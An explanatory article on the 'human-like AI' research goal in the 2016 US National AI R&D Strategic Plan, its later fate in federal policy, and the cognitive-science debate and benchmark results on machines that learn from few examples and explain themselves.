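# Human-like AI that learns from few examples and explains itself: a research goal of the 2016 US National AI R&D Strategic Plan

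## What did the 2016 plan ask for, and what became of the request?

US government science planners used the phrase "human-like AI" in 2016 to mean artificial intelligence that learns and performs tasks as people do and explains itself to them, not machines that look or feel human. The phrase appears in the heading of one paragraph, "Fostering research on human-like AI", in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the government's first research plan for the field. Federal officials reprinted the paragraph in 2019 and left it out in 2023. Parts of it have since appeared in other federal documents under other names.

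In June 2016 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, called for an AI research plan. An interagency task force wrote it in about four months. Lynne Parker, then a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, then head of the intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, co-chaired the task force. Its members came from agencies including the National Security Agency, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI-related research, and the plan did not redirect any of it. In the plan's covering letter, dated 13 October 2016, Bryan Biegel and James Kurose wrote that it set no research agendas for individual agencies, which would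 continue to follow their own missions and budgets.

The task force sorted its priorities into seven strategies:

1. long-term research
2. collaboration between people and AI
3. ethical, legal and societal questions
4. safety and security
5. shared datasets and test environments
6. standards and benchmarks
7. the research workforce

All of the plan's strategies followed the rule that federal money should go to research that companies are unlikely to pay for, because a firm that funds basic knowledge cannot keep the benefits to itself. Human-like AI is the sixth of nine lines of long-term research listed under Strategy 1, so including it also meant betting that industry would not do the work.

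Training is the process by which a machine-learning system acquires a skill. The system makes a guess, a program scores it, and small changes to the system's internal numbers, called weights, make the next guess slightly better. This repeats over thousands or millions of examples. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Few-shot learning means learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples, and one-shot learning means learning it from a single example. The task force used the second term loosely, crediting most humans elsewhere in the 2016 plan with "one-shot" learning "from only a few examples". An explanation is an account of why a system produced its output. A faithful explanation gives the actual reason, rather than one that only sounds plausible.

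### The paragraph, claim by claim

The item is eight sentences long and begins with explanation. The task force wrote in the 2016 plan that human-like AI "requires systems to explain themselves in ways that people can understand". The item doesn't require the explanations to be faithful to how the system works, so a system could meet the requirement as written with fluent but inaccurate accounts of itself.

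The task force then predicted that systems that explain themselves would lead to a new generation of intelligent tutors and assistants that help people with their tasks. The link to tutors is easy to see, since tutoring is mostly explaining, but the task force gave no argument for the less obvious link to assistants.

The rest of the passage is about learning. The task force described a "significant gap" between the way current algorithms work and the way people learn. It wrote that people can learn from a few examples, from formal instruction or "hints", or by watching somebody else do the task, as medical students watch an established doctor carry out a complex procedure. These abilities are different, and a machine could be good at one and very bad at the others. Learning from few examples means needing less data. Learning from instruction means turning words into a skill, possibly with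 no examples at all. Learning by observation means working out what another person is trying to do from their movements.

The item's evidence for the gap is a comparison with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind. The item ends with the nearly circular claim that more research on achieving human-like AI would bring systems closer to that goal.

The item cites no source, although the plan has more than seventy footnotes by that page. It also sets no budget, measure or deadline. These last omissions matter most for judging whether the request has been met, because the item doesn't specify what level of sample efficiency would count as success or how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. It gives the systems a modest role, which is to assist people. Strategy 2 of the 2016 plan covers how people and machines work together. There the task force distinguished AI that supports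 a human decision-maker, AI that steps in when the human is overloaded, and AI that does the job in the human's place.

The item also doesn't explain why explaining and learning belong in one paragraph. The best answer is six pages earlier, in a short history of AI as a series of waves. In the 1980s engineers wrote down experts' knowledge as if-then rules. From the 2000s they let systems learn from large amounts of data. The 2016 plan describes the field as entering "a possible third wave", of "explanatory and general AI technologies". These systems would build explanatory models of real-world phenomena, which "could enable rapid learning in AI systems". A learner that knows why boats float does not need a thousand pictures of floating boats, and can also explain the reason to a person who asks. On this reading, a model of what causes what would provide both explanation and sample efficiency.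 The task force said only "could", but this is a real hypothesis, and the item is much weaker without it.

### Checking the Go comparison

The task force wrote in the 2016 plan that a master-level Go player would have played "only a few thousand games", and that a person would need "hundreds of years" to play as many games as AlphaGo's training took. The plan gives no calculation for either figure, but the arithmetic is easy to do from the training details DeepMind had published nine months earlier.

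*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang, Maddison and colleagues, 2016) described a neural network that first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from the records of about 160,000 games played on an internet server. It then improved by playing 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. The team then generated 30 million more self-play games and used one position from each to teach a second network to judge who was winning.

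| Games used in training | Number | Time for a person at 1 game a day | Time for a person at 10 games a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, studied from records | 160,000 | about 440 years | about 44 years |
| Self-play, to choose better moves | 1.28 million | about 3,500 years | about 350 years |
| Self-play, to judge positions | 30 million | about 82,000 years | about 8,200 years |

The task force's imaginary master could reasonably play one game a day, or 3,650 games in ten years. At that pace, "hundreds of years" is a good estimate for the human games. It also works for the smaller batch of self-play games if the person plays ten a day. It is far too short for the 30 million games, which would take 500 years at about 164 games a day.

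So the task force either counted only the human games or picked a round phrase that sounded large. Either way, the error weakens its own case, because the true difference in the amount of practice was far larger than the item suggests. The figure for the master also looks too low. The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, whose 2017 paper is the best-known scientific programme for human-like learning, guessed that Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in March 2016, had played around 50,000 games. The 30 million is still 600 times that number.

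The training stages also complicate the item's account of how people and machines differ. AlphaGo did begin by observing others, in a sense, since it started from records of human play, but it could not learn much from only a few games.

### The 2019 update: the same words, and some new programmes

In September 2018 federal officials asked the public how the plan should change. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* (2019), none of the nearly 50 responses called for removing any of the seven strategies. The officials therefore kept the 2016 text, put new material in shaded boxes above it, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with the private sector. The item on human-like AI reappears word for word, including its mention of AlphaGo.

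They did warn that some of the original details might be out of date, and the Go example was one. In 2017 DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. But it needed 4.9 million games of self-play to reach that level. The complaint behind the example still applied, because a person playing ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play that many.

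The new material in the 2019 update has similar aims to the old item but doesn't mention it. Officials called for machine learning that can "interactively and persistently learn" and for work on commonsense reasoning, and wrote that AI applications must be explainable before they can become widespread. They also described understanding human intelligence as a "grand challenge" that needs shared resources and infrastructure, citing the response of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society in the United States.

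By then money was moving too, most visibly at DARPA. In September 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign of new and existing programmes worth more than $2 billion over several years. The 2019 update lists its aims, which include cutting the inefficient use of data, explainability and commonsense reasoning. Two programmes from this period come close to the item's learning goal:

- Machine Common Sense, announced in October 2018, had one strand in which researchers tried to build systems that learn about objects, agents and places as infants do, with tests drawn from the developmental milestones of children up to 18 months old. In another strand, systems were to pick up common sense by reading the web.
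- Learning with Less Labels had what the item lacked, a number. Its target was to cut the labelled data needed to train a model by a factor of a million.

Crediting the human-like AI item with any of this would be a mistake, because DARPA had invited proposals for its Explainable AI programme in August 2016, two months before the plan came out. John Launchbury of DARPA sat on the task force, and in early 2017 he was presenting the agency's own version of the three-wave history. DARPA's programme managers may well have influenced the plan, or both may have reflected what many researchers were saying at the time.

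### The 2023 update: the item goes

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) rewrote Strategy 1 as ten lines of effort, none of them on human-like AI. It merged the lines on general-purpose AI and scalable systems, and added lines on federated learning (training a shared model on data that stays on many devices), simulations that mirror physical objects, and the sustainability of computing.

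The change of vocabulary is clearest in a neighbouring passage. In 2016 the task force described many AI algorithms as aiming to address "open challenges with human-like solutions", and the 2023 update replaced "human-like solutions" with "general-purpose systems". A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, by any method and after any amount of training, so a model trained on most of the internet can be one. A human-like system, in the 2016 sense, is supposed to reach that ability the way people do, which such a model need not do.

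Small parts of the item remain elsewhere in Strategy 1. The 2023 update calls for research on "explaining and interpreting model outputs" in a passage about large models such as GPT-4. It also says that a better theory of deep networks (the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI) could lead to designs that need less data. The paragraph on robots says they should "learn a repertoire of physical movements from human teachers", but that phrase was already in the robotics paragraph in 2016.

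The update doesn't explain the omission, so the two possible reasons given here are guesses. One is that public comments shifted the plan's emphasis towards Strategies 3 and 4, since most of the more than 60 comments officials received in 2022 dealt with ethics or with safety and security. The other is that, by 2023, large language models had made "general-purpose" the natural term for what the field was building.

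### 2025 and 2026: a new plan promised

In April 2025 the Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 text. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence…* (2025) invited ideas for the next three to five years, "with particular attention on areas that industry is unlikely to address". The quoted phrase comes from the 2016 plan. The notice's examples include human-AI interaction, "architectures beyond deep learning", and systems that can reason and adapt in changing environments. Neither learning from few examples nor explanation is on the list, although a proposal for either could have fitted under those headings.

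Three months later, explanation returned in a different form in the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It promised a new research plan, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that would give priority to interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. According to the Action Plan, developers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to rely on in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. This differs from the 2016 item, which was about systems that explain themselves to ordinary users, whereas in interpretability research specialists study the system and explain it.

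One sentence in a budget memorandum comes closest to reviving the whole item. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) told agencies in September 2025 to emphasise "data-efficient and high-performance AI techniques" together with the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems. This paired sample efficiency with explanation again, in a document that agencies must consult when they draw up their budgets. However, the memorandum does not refer to how people learn, and it treats data efficiency as a desirable engineering property. Michael Kratsios had also signed the letter that introduced the 2019 update.

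The revival ended with the equivalent memorandum for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which mentions neither data efficiency nor interpretability. Its AI priority is the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought present the mission as a way to avoid fields of AI research "where private capital is already abundant". The government used the same reasoning in 2016, when it expected companies to neglect fundamental work on how machines learn and so put that work in its plan. By 2026 companies were spending so heavily on AI that this reasoning led Kratsios and Vought to favour AI as an instrument for physics, chemistry and biology. They do not address whether private money is going into learning from few examples or mostly into larger models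 and more data.

Parts of the 2016 request still appear in national security policy. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, has an appendix of critical technologies. Its entry for AI includes "Interpretability and control" and gives "continual learning", the ability to keep learning after initial training, as an example of next-generation techniques. Continual learning is somewhat related to the 2016 request because people learn continually, but the appendix describes no research and sets no target.

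The new research plan does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, and the 2028 memorandum does not mention it. Under the White House's August strategy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council are to coordinate more detailed strategies or plans for each listed technology, including AI. These would serve national security aims and need not replace a general plan for AI research. The 2023 update, which does not include the human-like AI item, remains the most recent in the series that began in 2016.

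## What would a machine need in order to learn as people do?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), four cognitive scientists argued at length for an idea that the task force only hinted at, that a model of what causes what could support both explanation and fast learning. They listed the abilities they thought a machine would need and proposed two tests of progress. The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2016, six months before the plan, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a reply.

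The four shared the task force's goal and used the same phrase, "human-like AI". The human-like AI item documents no influence in either direction. The closest thing to a link is that the National Science Foundation, where the task force's co-chair Lynne Parker worked, helped fund the paper through the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. That is weak evidence of influence, since the foundation funds a great deal of American AI research.

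### Recognising patterns and building models

Lake and colleagues contrast two accounts of learning. In pattern recognition, the learner searches a large set of examples for features that go with a label or a reward, and uses them to predict the next case. In model building, the learner works out how some part of the world operates. It can then use this model to explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan.

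A learner with a model of toy blocks and a pattern recogniser can both judge whether a tower will fall. If somebody glues two blocks together, or the red blocks turn out to be much heavier than the rest, the learner with a model changes one fact and works out the result, while the pattern recogniser may need a new set of examples for each change. Facebook researchers had recently trained a network, PhysNet, to predict whether small towers would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to answer that single question about towers of two to four blocks. People answer many such questions with no further training, although they have spent years handling objects.

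Building a model takes effort, but the learner can then reuse it to answer questions that did not come up in training. The argument about sample efficiency rests mainly on this reuse.

Lake and colleagues mostly use "explanation" to mean a process inside the learner, which makes sense of what it observes by finding the causes. The task force wanted systems that explain themselves to people, which also takes language. Lake and colleagues left language for later because infants have the other abilities before they can talk. In their reply to the commentaries, they added that people may have no insight into the computations behind their own grasp of physics, just as people cannot report how they recognise a face. A machine could therefore have an excellent causal model and still be unable to tell anyone what is in it.

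### The ingredients

Two of the abilities on the list appear in infancy, and the four authors call them "start-up software". One is intuitive physics. By two months, babies expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. By about six months, they expect liquids to behave differently from solids. The authors favour the hypothesis that people run something like a video game's physics engine in their heads, a rough simulation good enough to predict the next few moments.

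The other is intuitive psychology, an understanding that people and animals have goals and beliefs. If one figure heads for a box and another blocks its way, most viewers, including infants, see the second figure as a nuisance. But if the box contains something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, blocking the way is kind. A learner that relied on surface cues would need a new exception for each such case, whereas one that assumes others choose efficient means to their ends can infer what they want and believe from what they do. Such inference matters for the 2016 plan's medical student, who learns by watching. Someone who sees an expert player steer around the birds in a video game can conclude that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

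Causal models extend this kind of understanding to new subjects. A causal model represents the process that produces what the learner observes, which is a stricter requirement than imitating the results well. Some neural networks could already generate convincing handwritten digits by steps that had nothing in common with moving a pen. Knowing the real process helps a learner understand which features matter and why some, such as wings, feathers and flight, occur together.

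Compositionality means building new ideas by recombining known parts. An adult who sees a two-wheeled personal transporter for the first time can think of it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post and handlebars on top. These parts are familiar from scooters and bicycles, so the adult has little left to learn.

The psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term "learning to learn" in 1949 to describe how experience with earlier tasks speeds up the learning of later ones. Machines could already do some of this in 2016. A system called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating networks that played them well. It could then practice a new game for one or two million frames and reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. That is still about five to nine hours of play, while Lake and colleagues reported from casual observation that people reach such scores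 in minutes. They suspected that experience with many games would not close the gap unless the machine stored what it learned as causal models with reusable parts.

The last ingredient is a way to speed up the others, because rich models are slow to use. A network can learn to predict the answer that slow reasoning would reach, and so skip most of the steps. There is also good evidence that the brain combines two ways of choosing actions. "Model-free" control relies on stored estimates of how well each action has worked, which makes it fast but rigid. "Model-based" control is slower because it works through the likely consequences, but it adapts at once when the goal changes. The paper credits AlphaGo with already combining quick pattern recognition with a search through possible moves.

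### The Characters Challenge, with one example worked through

The standard benchmark for recognising handwritten digits had 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks misread only 0.2% of new ones, close to human performance. In the Characters Challenge, the learner sees only one example of an unfamiliar character, then must recognise the character in other people's handwriting, draw new examples of it, and break it into its parts. It must also invent new characters in the style of a few related ones.

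Two of the four authors had a partial solution. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program includes some randomness, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings. It works like this:

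1. Choose how many strokes the character has and how many smaller movements make up each stroke.
2. Build each stroke from a library of simple pen movements, in which each movement affects what is likely to come next.
3. Position each stroke, either independently or at the start, at the end or partway along an earlier stroke.
4. Draw the character with a little wobble, shift and stretch, and turn the pen's path into inked pixels.

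The first three steps define the character, and the fourth produces one drawing of it. The method learns its library of movements, and how often people use various numbers of strokes, from a background set of 30 alphabets that excludes the test alphabets.

Now give it one image of a new character. The task is to run the process backwards and find the program that probably produced the image. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, scores each candidate:

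P(program, drawing | image) ∝ P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is how plausible the program is as a character, judging by the background alphabets. The second is how plausible this drawing is as an instance of that character, and the third is how well the drawing accounts for the ink. Suppose the image looks like a capital T. One candidate program has a horizontal stroke and a vertical stroke that starts halfway along it. Another has three strokes that happen to meet. Both fit the ink, but the second needs an extra stroke and a coincidence, so it will usually get a lower score.

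There are too many possible programs to check every one, so the method uses quick rules of thumb to propose some ways of splitting the image into strokes, then refines the best ones. For one image in the paper, the top program had a log-probability of −505 and the runner-up −593. If these are natural logarithms, the first was about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second. To recognise the character elsewhere, the method adjusts its best programs to each new image and measures how well they fit. The correct match scored −646, and two wrong ones scored −1,276 and −1,794.

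A single image doesn't show how much a character varies from one writer to the next. The method learns this from the background alphabets, which is a concrete example of learning to learn.

In the main test, people and machines saw one image of a new character and had to find that character among 20 that someone else had drawn from the same alphabet.

| Learner | Errors after one example |
|---|---|
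| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, a neural network specialised for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Bayesian Program Learning without learning to learn | 11.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Bayesian Program Learning without compositionality | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |
| Random guessing | 95% |

The rows with an ingredient removed are the most informative, because they show that each one contributed to this program's performance. The evidence for causality is less direct. In one test, judges watched films of a person and the program drawing the same character, and they picked out the machine 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers scrambled what the program had learned about the order and direction of strokes, judges picked it out 71% of the time. With finished drawings instead of films, judges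 identified the machine only 52% of the time.

Background experience affected the networks more than the program. When the researchers cut that experience from 30 alphabets to five, the program's error rate stayed close to 4%, while the standard convolutional network's rose to between 22% and 24%.

However, the comparison somewhat favored the program, because it learned from recorded pen movements as well as images, while the networks had only the images. Its designers had also programmed it to treat characters as made of strokes. Lake and colleagues admitted that some of the structure behind its success was built in, and that people might learn that structure for themselves. They also considered the challenge unfinished. For instance, people know that the bar across a 7 is optional, but the program had no good way to treat a 7 with the bar and a 7 without it as the same character.

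### The Frostbite Challenge

In Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, avoids bears and birds, and must get inside before time runs out. The challenge for a machine is to learn the game as fast as a person does, and then to play it with other goals.

The machine baseline was DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns from the screen pixels and the score. It uses model-free learning, so it estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring without representing how the game works. It equalled or beat a professional games tester on 29 of 49 Atari games, but Frostbite, which rewards planning several steps ahead, was among its worst. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, also tried Frostbite after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube.

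| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | about 2 hours | 100% (4,335 points) |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with better replay of past experience | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | full training | 83% |
| Ullman | about 5 minutes | 81% (3,520 points) |
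| Ullman | 15 minutes | 180% (7,810 points) |
| Tenenbaum | about 5 minutes | 94% (4,060 points) |
| Tenenbaum | at most 20 minutes | 155% (6,710 points) |

A further variant of the network reached 96%. For comparison, random play earns about 1.5% of the professional's score.

This is a very weak experiment on people. Both players co-wrote the paper, and each of their scores comes from a single game, while the professional's is an average over 30. Ullman also scored slightly lower after ten minutes than after five. But the gap in practice time is so large that better measurements would hardly change the conclusion.

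Besides speed, the test includes adapting to new goals. Lake and colleagues listed eleven for someone who already knows the game, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, or beating a friend by just enough not to embarrass them. A person can attempt any of these straight away, but the DQN would need retraining because it has learned only which actions raise the score. The last goal is to teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible. This is the closest either challenge comes to what the task force wanted from explanation, but Lake and colleagues offered no way to score it.

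### Are the ingredients necessary, and must somebody build them in?

An obvious objection to both challenges is that the people had a head start. In his commentary *Deep-learning networks and the functional architecture of executive control*, the cognitive scientist Richard Cooper objected to the statistic that the DQN had almost 500 times as much practice as the professional, because the professional arrived with a lifetime of experience and the network with "nothing but a learning algorithm". Lake and colleagues had expected this objection and largely agreed. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that the interesting problem is what form their prior knowledge takes. That is a fair answer, but it means the numbers measure how fast a prepared learner picks up one more task. They don't show that human learning is more efficient once childhood, let alone evolution, is counted.

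It also raises the question of where a machine should get its preparation. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett, Battaglia and 16 colleagues at DeepMind accepted the list of ingredients but wanted machines to acquire them with as little human design as possible. They wrote that designers can draw on mature sciences of physics and psychology, but that nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Lake and colleagues had criticised a DeepMind network for needing extensive pre-training before it could draw new characters from one example. The DeepMind researchers replied that the decision to build characters from strokes also relied on pre-training, in the form of the designer's lifetime of reading and writing. Their network could also learn faces without any change to its design, which a program made of pen strokes could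 not do.

They also had a mechanism in mind. A network can train slowly on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning, and then pick up a new task from a few examples. The network would acquire prior knowledge through training, so nobody would have to write it in.

Hansen, Lampinen, Suri and colleagues (2017), in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, went further and saw many drawbacks in committing a system to compositional representations at all. They were exploring how deep networks could learn to build on earlier knowledge.

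In their reply, Lake and colleagues called learning without an engineer's help a valuable principle, but pointed out that DeepMind did not always follow it. AlphaGo's inputs included hand-chosen features of Go, such as how many stones a move would capture. Lake and colleagues proposed to find out first which ingredients work, building them in if necessary, and then to ask how a machine might learn them. This is a sensible research method, but it doesn't show that building the ingredients in will work better than having a machine learn them, and the four did not claim that it did. They deliberately left open whether the ingredients are innate or learned.

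Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, made a different criticism. They agreed that complex reasoning needs rich models, but thought the proposed idea of a model was too narrow to cover human thought. People recognise a cat in a photograph, a marble statue or a cloud, although very different processes produced the three. Someone carrying small creatures in a closed steel box knows they will still be inside on arrival, without knowing what they are, where they started or how they move. A physics simulation needs all of those details. Simulations can also be too good to match human thinking. The software that predicts falling blocks handles a gyroscope without difficulty, but most people find gyroscopes baffling.

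Proponents replied that a mental physics engine would be coarse, like the ones in games, and that experiments would have to establish how coarse. This answers the objection about precision reasonably well, but it deals less well with the steel box. A program could simulate the creatures from thousands of random starting positions and find that none escapes, whereas a person reaches the same conclusion from one fact about closed boxes. Davis and Marcus were probably right that some human knowledge takes the form of constraints on what can happen.

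Chater and Oaksford's *Theories or fragments?* may be the most awkward commentary for the task force's purposes. The two psychologists doubted that people have coherent intuitive theories at all. Most of us feel we understand how a fridge stays cold, but when asked to explain it, we can offer only a few sketchy pieces. Chater and Oaksford compared human knowledge to case law, in which each new case depends on loosely connected precedents. Lake and colleagues answered that even a shallow understanding of a fridge may be a small causal model with gaps. If Chater and Oaksford are even partly right, a machine that explained itself exactly as people do would often give poor explanations.

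Other commentators proposed adding ingredients such as emotion, a body, the ability to set one's own goals, and culture. Lake and colleagues accepted most of these as long-term aims and said they had chosen ingredients that engineers could start on immediately. They conceded that their account largely left out learning from other people. This gap is significant if one reads the paper as a scientific basis for the human-like AI item, because two of the item's three ways of learning, instruction and observation, depend on other people.

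The commentaries contain two disputes that are easy to confuse. One is whether human-like learning needs these ingredients, and DeepMind and Lake and colleagues agreed that it does. The results with parts removed support their view, but only for one program and one kind of task, and they cannot rule out a quite different learner that performs equally well. The claim is also hard to refute. Lake and colleagues allowed that a network might contain the ingredients in a form that looks nothing like symbols or rules, so a critic who built a successful network without them could always be told that it contained them in an unrecognized form. Performance on the two challenges is much easier to check than this claim.

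Researchers also disagreed about whether designers must supply the ingredients. Some hoped that much larger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough for deep learning to acquire whatever evolution and childhood give to people. Lake and his three colleagues thought the idea deserved further exploration but were "not sure it is a realistic one". They suspected that adjusting the weights of a fixed network might never build such representations from scratch, however much data it had, a prediction that events could contradict.

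## Can AI now learn from a few examples?

A trained model can now learn a new task from a few examples, and the best models do it very well. The leading models of late 2026 can work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical successful player needs. But training such a model takes thousands of times more words than a child hears while learning a language. Machines therefore use data efficiently when a trained model learns one more task, but very inefficiently over their training as a whole.

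### How a prompt can teach

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Developers give a neural network a huge collection of text and have it predict each next word or piece of a word from the text before it. They adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors. To predict well, the network often has to work out a pattern from earlier in the text, as in a list of translations or a set of solved exercises. Later stages of training use instructions and graded tasks. The developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

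In-context learning happens after training. The user puts instructions or examples in the prompt, and the model picks up the task with no change to its weights. Suppose a company labels its boxes with the first letters of the words on them, in reverse order. A user can teach the model this rule by stating it or by giving two examples: "green tea" becomes TG, and "old red barn" becomes BRO. Given "very cold coffee", the model should then answer CCV. The first example alone would not be enough, because TG also fits a rule that sorts the letters from Z to A. The second example excludes that rule, which would have produced ROB.

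In symbols, the model estimates

P_θ(answer | examples, question)

where θ stands for the weights. Training changes θ, while the prompt changes only what is to the right of the bar. That makes the lesson very cheap, but it also means that the model loses it when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it. The task force behind the 2016 plan listed examples and instruction as separate ways in which people learn, and in-context learning covers both.

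### Practice at learning

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary network to combine new words systematically, without adding symbolic machinery. The result helped to weaken a suspicion that Brenden Lake himself had shared in 2017, that training might never give a fixed network compositional representations.

The experiment used an invented language whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" means three circles of the colour before it, so "dax fep" is three red circles. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two circles of the colour before it, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. A learner who knows these rules can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and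 then answered 10 new instructions, some with longer answers than any they had studied.

The network had about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small learning problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Word meanings changed from one problem to the next, so instead of memorising them, the network had to get better at working out a new language from examples. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and gave the network the same test as the people.

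| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word for word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The researchers mixed human-style mistakes into the training examples at roughly the rate people made them, so the network was partly imitating human error. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

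One standard benchmark gives a network a single example of the command "jump" and then tests it on longer commands containing the word. Ordinary training produced errors on 99.27% of these commands, and the new method cut this to 0.22%. But the new method failed every time when benchmarks required longer outputs or new kinds of sentence structure. Lake and Baroni concluded that this training lets a network handle new problems of the kind it was trained on, but is not enough on its own for other kinds.

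A year later, in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) drew on this result to argue more generally that networks had failed the classic tests largely because their training didn't reward passing them. Forgetting is the clearest example. When engineers train a network on one task and then on another, they usually score it only on the current task, so losing the old skill doesn't lower its score. The remedy is to score the desired behaviour during training and provide many rounds of practice. Irie and Lake suggested that large language models get some of this practice without anyone planning it, because predicting varied text involves many small learning problems.

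*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that a network that had practised learning could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, the network did better when trials of one kind were grouped than when they were mixed.

All this supports the DeepMind researchers who argued in 2017 that a machine could acquire the ingredients through training. But human designers still played a part, because Lake and Baroni chose the kinds of grammar the network practised on, even though they built no grammar into it.

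### The Characters Challenge since 2015

Three years after releasing Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed what other researchers had done with it. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reported real progress at recognising a character from one example, but much of it was on easier versions of the test. Many teams had the machine tell apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same one. They also enlarged the practice set by rotating characters and counting the results as new ones.

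To see how much this mattered, the three retested a leading method, the prototypical network, which had practised on many small recognition problems.

| Version of the test | Prototypical network's errors | Bayesian Program Learning's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets, 40 for practice, with rotated characters | 4.0% | not tested |
| Same alphabet, 30 for practice, with rotated characters | 6.0% | not tested |
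| Same alphabet, 30 for practice | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Same alphabet, 5 for practice | 29.3–30.8% | 4.0–4.3% |

The bottom row is closest to human experience, since most people know only one or a few alphabets. Another network had an error rate of 1.5% on same-alphabet problems, compared with 4.5% for people, but its training included both rotated characters and distorted images. The 4.5% figure also probably overstates human error, because participants answered quickly and earned nothing for accuracy.

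Researchers paid less attention to the rest of the challenge. By 2019 no new method had attempted all five Omniglot tasks, and networks that drew new examples often varied them too much or too little. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reported that most published work on recognition still used the easier version with different alphabets. These results don't test the central requirement, which is that a single learner can do all five tasks after practising on a handful of alphabets. A current frontier model would be a poor candidate for that test because the characters have been online for more than a decade and the model has probably seen them.

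### Frostbite, and two hours of play

Atari 100k is a closer successor to the Frostbite Challenge. It tests a program on 26 Atari games, including Frostbite, and allows only 100,000 actions per game. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) explains that this is about 1.85 hours of play, compared with the 924 hours that DeepMind's original network had at Frostbite.

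Researchers report results on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that averages 110.4% across the games. Its developers reran an earlier system, STORM, which reached 114.2%. As of March 2025, the best-performing program was EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible futures before each move.

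Most of these programs learn a world model, a network that predicts how the screen and score will change after each action. They then practise in games simulated by this network, which don't count towards the two hours. This is a version of the model building that Lake and his co-authors recommended, although the programs learn the model from pixels, without built-in intuitive physics.

The averages hide very uneven play. The percentages below follow from the raw scores in *Simulus* (2025), which describes another program of this type.

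| Game | Random play | Human | Simulus | On the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 93.5 | 778% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 148.9 | 511% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 687.2 | 7% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 102.4 | 6% |

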